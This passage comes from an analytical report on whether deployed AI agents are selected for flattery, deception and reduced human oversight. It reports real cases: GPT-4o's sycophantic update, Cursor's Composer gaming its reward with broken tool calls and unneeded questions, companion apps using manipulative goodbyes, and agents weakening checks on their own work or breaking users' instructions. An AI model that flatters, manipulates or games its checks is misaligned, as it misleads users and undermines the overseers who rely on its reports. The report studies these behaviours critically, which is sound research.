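Higher usage can coincide with worse business because an agent that fails and retries uses more tokens, which raises its developer's bill and makes the model appear more popular. Between 2024 and April 2026, agents' share of spending on OpenRouter rose more slowly than their share of tokens because the price per agentic token fell.

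Researchers have linked the OpenRouter data to stock returns and job advertisements. Those two analyses and the spending figures for whole companies don't measure how honestly an agent behaves, so they can't show whether deception earns money.

### What each record identifies

| Record | Identifies a variant? | Share of use over time? | Descent? | Behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter logs (Aubakirova and colleagues; Borri and colleagues; Demirer and colleagues) | Model version and some applications, but not the prompt | Yes, in tokens; spending under licence | Only through model names | Only whether the model called a tool |
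| MCP servers (Stein) | The tools, but not the agent using them | Downloads, for some servers | Only whether AI helped write the code | Only what the tools allow |
| Instruction files (Zarzycki) | The instructions, but not the model | No | Shared text and edit histories | Only what the rules demand |
| Changes to rules (Cai and colleagues) | Individual rules | No | Edit histories | Whether a project's files follow the rule |
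| Business spending (*The Multi-Lab Enterprise*) | Only the supplier | Yearly | No | No |

The gaps are hard to fill by combining rows because the records share no identifier. A project's instruction file doesn't show which OpenRouter account, if any, runs agents on that project, and a download of an MCP server doesn't show which model called the server.

Models are the exception, since both usage data and benchmark results are recorded by model name. Demirer and colleagues matched OpenRouter's usage figures to benchmark scores for about half of the models, which accounted for 87 percent of tokens. Weighted by tokens, the median capability of these models rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year, on an index where the best model scored just over 0.7.

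This is a usage-weighted trait measured over time in a real market, but the trait is capability, and the scores come from tests outside deployment. An analyst could replace the capability score with each model's rate of false reports on a standard set of failed tasks. The result would still not reflect differences caused by the prompt, so it would not have shown the support company's switch to prompt B.

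## Do versions that please users displace more honest ones?

Companies have data that public usage figures lack. They can give two versions of a product to different users, record which version people come back to, and read what each version told them. OpenAI and the coding-tool company Cursor have both described cases in which learning from users' reactions produced unwanted behaviour that the company later removed.

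OpenAI's case concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them whether or not they are right. Sycophancy is deception if it leaves someone with a false belief, such as that a poor business plan is sound, and makes them more likely to use the model again. Most of the evidence on sycophancy comes from chatbots, so it applies only indirectly to agents that carry out tasks.

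### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In the last part of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

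OpenAI then ran automated tests of the new model's skills, such as maths and coding. The results looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. It next ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using another version. Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that users liked the update.

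Some of the experienced staff who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

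Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the update had beaten other versions in A/B tests. Engineers had made many candidates with slightly different training recipes and tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

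The two accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem.

### Training on approval and choosing by approval

User approval affected the update at two stages. First, training on thumbs-up ratings changed how the candidates behaved, much as El and Zou's training did in their simulated markets. Then, choosing HH over the other candidates was selection among variants.

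The effect of training could be measured separately from the effect of choosing among the trained candidates. Suppose the old version flattered users in 10 percent of its responses, and three candidates did so in 14, 16 and 24 percent. Training would have raised the average from 10 to 18 percent, and choosing the third candidate would have added another six percentage points. If all three candidates had flattered users 18 percent of the time, the choice would have added nothing.

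Neither account gives such rates for the rejected candidates, so it isn't clear how much selection contributed. OpenAI's teams investigated and blamed training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. HH may also have brought people back for other reasons, such as better memory, and the flattery may simply have come along with those improvements.

At the very least, the A/B test failed to correct the fault. People who give a thumbs-up to flattery will probably also prefer the flattering version in a comparison, so measuring approval is a poor way to detect a model that has learned to seek it.

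The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, is a clearer case of hitchhiking. It dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman soon conceded that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Hundreds of millions of people therefore got a milder form of flattery back as part of a more capable model.

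### Cursor's coding agent

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version, or checkpoint, if it passes tests for serious regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day.

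In A/B testing of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3 percent faster.

But Cursor's agent, Composer, also found two ways to avoid penalties. One was to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor's training system at first threw out any example with an incorrect tool call, so those failures didn't count against Composer. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

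The other loophole was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code. Such a question is helpful when a request is ambiguous, and a user who received an unnecessary one might well have taken it as a sign of care. But over many checkpoints, the share of responses that contained an edit fell steeply. Staff monitoring this share noticed the fall and changed the reward.

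The share of edits that users keep could not have exposed this problem, and might even have risen because of it. Suppose users make 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, and keep 95 percent of the easy edits and half of the hard ones. An agent that attempts every request makes 100 edits, of which users keep 86. An agent that answers every hard request with a question makes only the 80 easy edits, of which users keep 76. The share of edits kept rises from 86 to 95 percent, but users get ten fewer useful edits.

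Most of this was change within a lineage, because each checkpoint replaced its parent without having to beat rivals. Frequent releases also give small changes more chances to add up, even though each version looks much like its parent, a problem Lin and colleagues describe. At full speed, Cursor could release 100 checkpoints in about three weeks.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than on a benchmark, because people with work to do are less forgiving, so each exploit serves as a bug report. This seems right for code that breaks when someone runs it, but it's less convincing for the clarifying questions, which Cursor found through its own monitoring.

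### Do people prefer to be flattered?

HH's success in testing could have been specific to that model. Experiments that change only how agreeable an AI is give a better idea of what users reward.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two such experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read an AI response that either took that person's side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

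In both experiments, people rated the flattering AI's responses 9 percent higher for quality and trusted it 6 to 9 percent more. They also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the version published in *Science* in March 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

Fortune (2026) quotes the published paper's conclusion that "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement." The evidence doesn't fully support this, because participants only reported their intentions after a single session, and nobody recorded whether they came back. In the live experiment, the alternative AI was instructed to find fault, so people may have been avoiding a hostile adviser more than seeking a flattering one.

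*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, dealt with the second problem. In it, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

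The preference doesn't seem to wear off quickly. The same researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three AIs or to none, and those with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than the other groups did and felt increasingly understood.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. One of its planned remedies was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But if users are still happier with a flattering model after three weeks, a longer test may also favor the flattering model.

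The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before some decisions, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. Afterwards they said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, knowing that their answer might count.

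About 65 percent of people wanted the same chatbot again. The figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic chatbot, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People also found that chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The underlying model made a larger difference in this experiment. People were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on the newer GPT-5.2 than if it ran on GPT-4o.

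The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, which helps reconcile these results. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Participants gave a deliberately objective AI an average satisfaction rating of 3.76, compared with 4.41 for an ordinary one. Their ratings of two versions that were more sycophantic didn't differ significantly from those of the ordinary one.

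People appear to penalise an AI that is less agreeable than they are used to, but not to reward extra agreement much. Biologists use the term *stabilising selection* for cases where an intermediate value of a trait does best. Such competition would make a much blunter model hard to sell, but it would not make flattery grow without limit. The effect may also depend on the topic, since people who want comfort after a quarrel could value agreement more than people weighing an investment.

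OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 fits this pattern. The model replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and was less validating. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting people choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a friendly one, which leaves part of the selection to each user.

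### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Companies that make companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, have a more direct interest in keeping people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user 200 times on each app, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye.

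On average, 37.4 percent of replies from five of the apps were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. Flourish is run as a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so incentives may explain the difference. But Chai and Talkie both carried advertising, and their rates were 13.5 and 57 percent. The audit covers a single period, so it can't show whether the more manipulative apps gained users.

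The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Intention to quit (0–100) |
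|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than a polite farewell did. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect, even for replies that seemed designed to cause guilt. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent in response to all five tactics. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measured only time or messages would count those messages as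 engagement.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity message worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. The message is deceptive if the companion has nothing in particular to add.

If a company chose among these replies by session length alone, any of the five manipulative ones would beat the polite farewell. If it also rejected replies that made people want to quit, it would drop the needy and coercive ones, which are the crudest. It would keep the curiosity message, which held people longest and did not significantly raise their intention to quit.

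### When nobody complains

Both companies found the unwanted behaviour and reversed it, which supports Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication. HH won its A/B test but was public for only about four days. User complaints selected against it, outweighing the better return rate that had led to its launch. OpenAI has since promised to treat such faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good.

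But HH's flattery was extreme enough to become a joke, while GG's milder flattery survived. Complaints seem to work best against sudden, obvious changes, much as buyers in Ely and Szentes's model detect large deviations but miss small ones.

Users often can't recognise flattery that affects them. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) quotes the linguist Dan Jurafsky, a senior author of that study, as saying that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

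An informal test in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* shows why sycophancy can be hard to notice. The writer told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed with "part of that". In a fresh conversation the writer claimed the opposite, and ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes." Each answer was reasonable and came with caveats. Only someone who compared the two conversations would see the shift, and ordinary users have no reason to have both.

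Noticing a behaviour doesn't always drive users away. People rated the companion's curiosity message as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but were no more inclined to quit. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users valued its validation as emotional support, while about 1.3 percent of the discussions in its sample described a loss of trust.

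Serious harm can also be too rare to affect the figures. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, the share of users returning would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An A/B test on a small group would almost certainly miss a change that small, and a slight increase in everyone else's satisfaction would outweigh it.

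Cursor's unnecessary questions show that a company can catch a fault without waiting for complaints if it already measures something the fault affects. But the support agent's supposed search for a cheaper plan might not affect any figure the company tracks.

### Has flattery increased across models?

If pleasing versions were steadily displacing more honest ones, newer models should tend to be more sycophantic. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

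Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. Sycophancy had risen only slightly since 2024, and the trend was not statistically significant. Even if the trend were real, at that rate models would need about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more flattering chatbot in their experiment.

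*The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 for generation 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0. The scores for 2.0 and 3.0 don't differ significantly.

A third comparison, by contrast, found that sycophancy had increased, the Russian site TechInsider reported in November. Stanford researchers reran tests for 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but sycophancy and two others had grown stronger.

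These studies use different questions and scoring, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A model could give the same balance of arguments as its predecessor while praising the user more warmly. A flat trend could mean that competition doesn't favour flattery, or that developers reached the level users like before the measurements began. Conlon and Schwardmann consider the second explanation consistent with their results.

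The date of a test matters as well. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, tested a model through the same API twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. On a chart of sycophancy by model name, the single point for that model would depend on the month it was tested.

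## Are agents that need less human approval spreading?

Selection could also act on how often an agent has to wait for human approval. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for approval by default before each action, such as running a command or editing a file. Users could change the settings to let it act without asking.

### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). They cover interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns. The agent's turn lasts from when it starts work until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

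| Measure | Whose use it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval: share of sessions with no manual approval | People who signed up after 19 September 2025 | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Interruptions: share of turns in which the user stops the agent midway | People who signed up after 19 September 2025 | About 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |
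| Longest runs: the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | All interactive use | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Questions: how often the agent stops to ask for clarification | 500,000 interactive sessions | More than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest |

Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. About 35 percent of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

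Runs grew longer in only a tiny fraction of use, since the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

The figures for auto-approval and interruptions compare users by experience, not by date, so they don't show that low-oversight configurations became more common overall. For example, if newcomers auto-approve 20 percent of their sessions and veterans 40 percent, and each group accounts for half of all sessions, the overall rate is 30 percent. If the newcomers' sessions then triple, the overall rate falls to 25 percent, although nobody has tightened their settings.

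Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. That is within the earlier range of 20 to 40 percent, and the two measures may differ, so they don't establish a rise. A clearer sign of spread is that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. But people who keep such a rule stay in the count, so the share can grow simply because accounts get older.

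### Figures from outside Anthropic

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Between February and September 2026, sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the final code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent of the total. Yet people did not correct agents noticeably less often. Claude Code users kept interrupting about 4.5 percent of turns and objecting to the results after roughly 46 percent of their prompts.

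These developers are early adopters, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it, which conflicts with Anthropic's results. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions the agent asks through a dedicated tool, which would miss any it writes in an ordinary reply.

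Other companies have published figures on how much work people hand over, but these don't measure approvals. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 80.6 percent of sampled individual users had given its coding agent, Codex, at least one task that OpenAI estimated would take a person over 30 minutes, and 25.6 percent had given it one of over eight hours. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyses 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026. Users sent few messages and the average session involved about 59 calls to a language model, but one month of data can't show a trend.

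### Three explanations

There are at least three reasons why people might approve fewer actions, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Prediction | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Users gain trust | The same person approves fewer actions over time, even with an unchanged model | Individual users' settings over time |
| Better models need less checking | Approvals fall when people move to a better model, including among newcomers | Approval rates by model for equally experienced users |
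| Low-oversight configurations outcompete others | Teams with fewer approvals deliver more and expand their use faster, or rivals copy their settings | Growth in use by configuration |

More experienced users auto-approve more often, which fits Anthropic's interpretation that trust builds up steadily. But users who reached 750 sessions may differ from those who didn't. For example, anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five sessions a day.

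Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If eight of the 20 and 12 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share of users who auto-approve rises from 20 percent to 40 percent, although nobody has changed a setting. People do seem to differ a lot in how much they let agents do without approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in their ratings, compared with 2.1 percent for differences between kinds of work.

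Experience is also hard to separate from model quality, because a user's later sessions tend to run on newer models. It would help to compare the tenth sessions of users who joined in October with those of users who joined in January, but Anthropic's published curve combines everyone who joined after the cut-off.

Anthropic tested whether better models explain the longer runs by looking at when the longest runs grew. If run length depended only on what models can do, it should have jumped with each release, but it rose smoothly. This is good evidence that model quality isn't the only cause. It could still be one of several, since people take time to switch models and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, both of which would smooth out a jump.

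The trend is less smooth when the data are separated by model. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses records from companies that run Claude Code. In those records, the longest runs stayed at about 70 to 100 minutes with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7, they exceeded 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. The new model may have made longer runs possible for a while, or its first users may have tried it on their largest tasks.

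The figures that best support this explanation come from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff also gained four months of practice over that period, which may also have reduced their interventions.

Even with the same model, how much an agent does per prompt depends partly on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and rated how well each user understood the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's led to 12. Much of that gap reflects other differences between sessions, but after controlling for model family, month and type of work, each step up the scale was still associated with 9 percent more actions. The ratings don't measure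 how much users trusted the agent.

Competition between configurations could explain the spread of agents that need less approval only if these agents deliver more and the extra output makes their use grow faster. There is some evidence that they deliver more. Anthropic reports that business customers who replaced manual approval with automated review submitted about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). This isn't a controlled comparison, and the teams that switched may already have been more productive.

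Jellyfish Research found that the longest turns produced an average of 0.404 commits, or saved changes to a project, compared with 0.020 for short turns. But if a short turn lasts one minute and a long one 90, short turns produce a commit every 50 minutes of agent time and long turns only one every 223 minutes. Long turns therefore look attractive if human attention is scarce, but not if agent time is expensive.

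Nobody has published growth figures by approval setting, so the link from output to growth is untested, but its effect could be large. If low-oversight configurations started with 20 percent of use and grew 25 percent faster than the rest each quarter, they would reach 38 percent within a year. That increase is close to the difference between Anthropic's new and experienced users, and it could happen without growing trust or better models.

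The published figures make it unlikely that better models alone explain the longer runs. But they don't distinguish growing trust from differences between users, and they provide little evidence for or against competition as an explanation.

A change in the mix of tasks could also reduce human involvement. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits. If complex tasks went from accounting for a fifth of all actions to half, the overall share of actions involving people would fall from 83 to 77 percent, even if no one changed any settings. Tasks in Claude Code did change. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent between October 2025 and April 2026.

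In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, replacing user approval of each action. A designer's decision like this can shift most of a population of agents at once, without users gaining trust or one configuration outcompeting another. Anthropic also notes that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users adjusting the cautious old default to suit themselves.

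### Fewer approvals can still mean effective oversight

An approval step protects people only if they read what they are approving. Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

In a controlled test, a research company hired by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but the decline suggests that people who receive fewer requests may judge each one better.

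Experienced users also appear to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which would explain why they auto-approve and interrupt more. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Interruptions are only a rough measure of this oversight, since about 17 percent of those Anthropic analysed happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

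Less reassuringly, the survey also found that developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards and tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can't make up for that, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code.

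Counts of approvals aren't enough to measure oversight, so any index would also have to include the harm that people or software prevent. Anthropic has published one comparison of harm, limited to sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Users chose their own settings, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, so it doesn't give the overall risk of either arrangement.

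Most of these figures also come from software development, so they may not carry over to work that is harder to check afterwards.

### No link between resistance and adoption

None of these trends shows agents resisting oversight. People or companies chose the settings, and a long run means only that nobody stopped the agent.

An agent that breaks its user's instructions may be showing resistance. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for cases where a developer objected to something an agent had done. They found 16,118, and in 38 percent of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction. The share of cases with a broken instruction grew over time, but the overall rate of problems fell, so broken instructions may have become less frequent. For example, if problems fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 sessions and the share with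 a broken instruction rose from 30 to 40 percent, these cases would fall from 30 to 24 per 1,000 sessions.

An agent that disobeys an instruction isn't always resisting oversight. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, which gave people more chances to intervene.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) comes closer to measuring resistance. It reports severe cases of agents weakening checks on their own work without permission in about 2 percent of public sessions.

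No available deployment data link an agent's resistance to correction with its adoption. Tang and colleagues could not compare models. One of their two datasets didn't record which model an agent used, and in the other, Claude models produced about 95 percent of the responses they analysed. Transluce calculated rates for each model, but developers had used the models for different tasks, so a higher rate might reflect the tasks rather than the model.

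## How can selection be told apart from chance, redesign and a change of users?

Suppose matching records of behaviour and adoption existed, and showed that agents with more false reports were gaining users. Selection for false reports could produce that pattern, but so could luck, rewritten prompts, an influx of new customers, or another trait those agents share. Biologists, linguists and economists face versions of this problem, and several of their methods need little more than shares, dates and a measured trait.

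### Measuring a variant's advantage

A variant with a constant advantage doesn't gain the same number of percentage points every week. Its share climbs slowly at first, fastest around 50 percent, and slowly again as it runs out of users to win. The odds, meaning the variant's share *p* divided by the share of all its rivals together, behave more simply. If the variant's use and its rivals' use each grow at a constant rate, the natural logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line. Its slope is the difference between the two growth rates:

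*advantage = change in ln(p / (1 − p)) ÷ number of weeks*

If a variant rises from 10 to 20 percent of use in eight weeks, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its use to its rivals' use goes from −2.20 to −1.39. This gives an advantage of 0.10 a week, which means the ratio grows by about 11 percent a week. A rise from 40 to 60 percent in eight weeks gives the same advantage, although it covers twice as many percentage points. With more than two dates, an analyst can fit a straight line to the logarithms.

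The slope can change even if the variant doesn't. Agent C in the earlier example always grew by 30 percent a month, but its advantage fell from 0.23 to 0.20 a month over the year because the faster-growing B made up a growing share of its competition. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues, 2022) describes another reason, using coronavirus variants. A variant that passes quickly from one person to the next gains share while an epidemic grows and loses it while the epidemic shrinks, even if each patient infects the same number of people as before. Similarly, an agent that newcomers find easy to set up might have an advantage only while the market is expanding.

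The slope measures how successful a variant is but doesn't show why. A price cut, a better model, a habit of reporting false successes, or luck could each produce a slope of 0.10 a week.

### How far shares move by chance

Biologists model luck by imagining a population in which nobody prefers anything. Suppose there are *N* customers, and each week every customer copies the choice that a randomly picked customer made the week before. An agent's share is then equally likely to drift up or down on average, but it rarely stays still. Its typical movement in one week is

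√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

If *N* is 100, the share of an agent with 10 percent of the market typically moves by three percentage points in a week by chance, and by about eight points over eight weeks, so a rise from 10 to 20 percent over eight weeks would be unremarkable. If *N* is 1,000, the typical movement over eight weeks is under three points, and the same rise would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

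This is the neutral version of the Wright–Fisher model, which geneticists developed for genes. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, apply it to competing forms of words. They add selection by changing the probability that each copy is of the variant in question from *p* to

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × *e*^(−*s*))

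This raises the logarithm of the odds by exactly *s*, so *s* is the same advantage as before, measured per round of copying. An agent with 10 percent of the market and an advantage of 0.10 would gain, on average, just under one point in a week. With *N* at 100, chance typically moves its share three points in either direction, so the advantage shows only over many weeks.

*N* depends on more than the number of users. Guerrero Montero and colleagues explain that in language it tends to rise with the number of speakers, but also depends on who talks to whom, how often people use a word and how long they remember hearing it. For agents, *N* would be far below the number of users if one manager picked a tool for 5,000 employees or if thousands of developers followed the same leaderboard. An analyst therefore has to infer the strength of chance from how much shares fluctuate.

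### The frequency increment test

Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, devised a simple test that compares a variant's overall trend with its fluctuations. It works as follows:

1. Record the variant's share *v* at three or more dates *t*.
2. Rescale each change in share: *Y*ᵢ = (*v*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ₋₁) / √(2*v*ᵢ₋₁(1 − *v*ᵢ₋₁)(*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁)).
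3. Calculate the average *Ȳ* and the variance *S*² of the *L* rescaled changes.
4. Calculate *Ȳ* / √(*S*²/*L*) and compare it with Student's *t* distribution with *L* − 1 degrees of freedom.

The rescaling is necessary because chance moves a share further when the share is near 50 percent and when more time passes between measurements. If chance alone causes the changes, the rescaled changes should average about zero. The value of *N* is not needed because *N* affects the average and the spread equally and cancels out.

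Here are two invented agents that both go from 10 to 20 percent in eight weeks:

| Agent | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10% | 12% | 15% | 17% | 20% | 9.3 |
| Erratic | 10% | 18% | 12% | 22% | 20% | 0.8 |

With four changes, the result must exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Chance explains the erratic agent's rise well but the steady agent's poorly, even though both have an advantage of 0.10 a week when calculated from their start and end points. The test needs at least three dates because two give only one change, which can't show how much the changes vary.

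The test works best for moderate advantages, because a very weak one can't be distinguished from noise, and a variant with a very strong one takes over the market before anyone has collected enough measurements. Starting from 10 percent, a variant with an advantage of 0.10 a week takes about a year to reach 95 percent, so a year of weekly data would suit the test well. If a platform made an agent the default and it took over within a fortnight, weekly data would contain too few measurements of the change for the test to be useful.

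Feder and colleagues tried their test on three mutations that had probably all helped laboratory yeast grow. It detected selection for two, and worked best when the researchers used only part of each record.

*Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017) applied the test to 36 American English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", using texts from 1810 to 2009. It ruled out chance at the 5 percent level for six verbs. The estimated false-discovery rate was 30 percent, so about two of the six are probably false positives. Chance alone was enough to explain most of the others, including the change from "burnt" to "burned". Selection may still have acted on those verbs, but too weakly to detect.

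Chance also had more influence on rare verbs than on common ones. If the same is true of agents, a little-used agent will more often lose out to a rival by chance alone.

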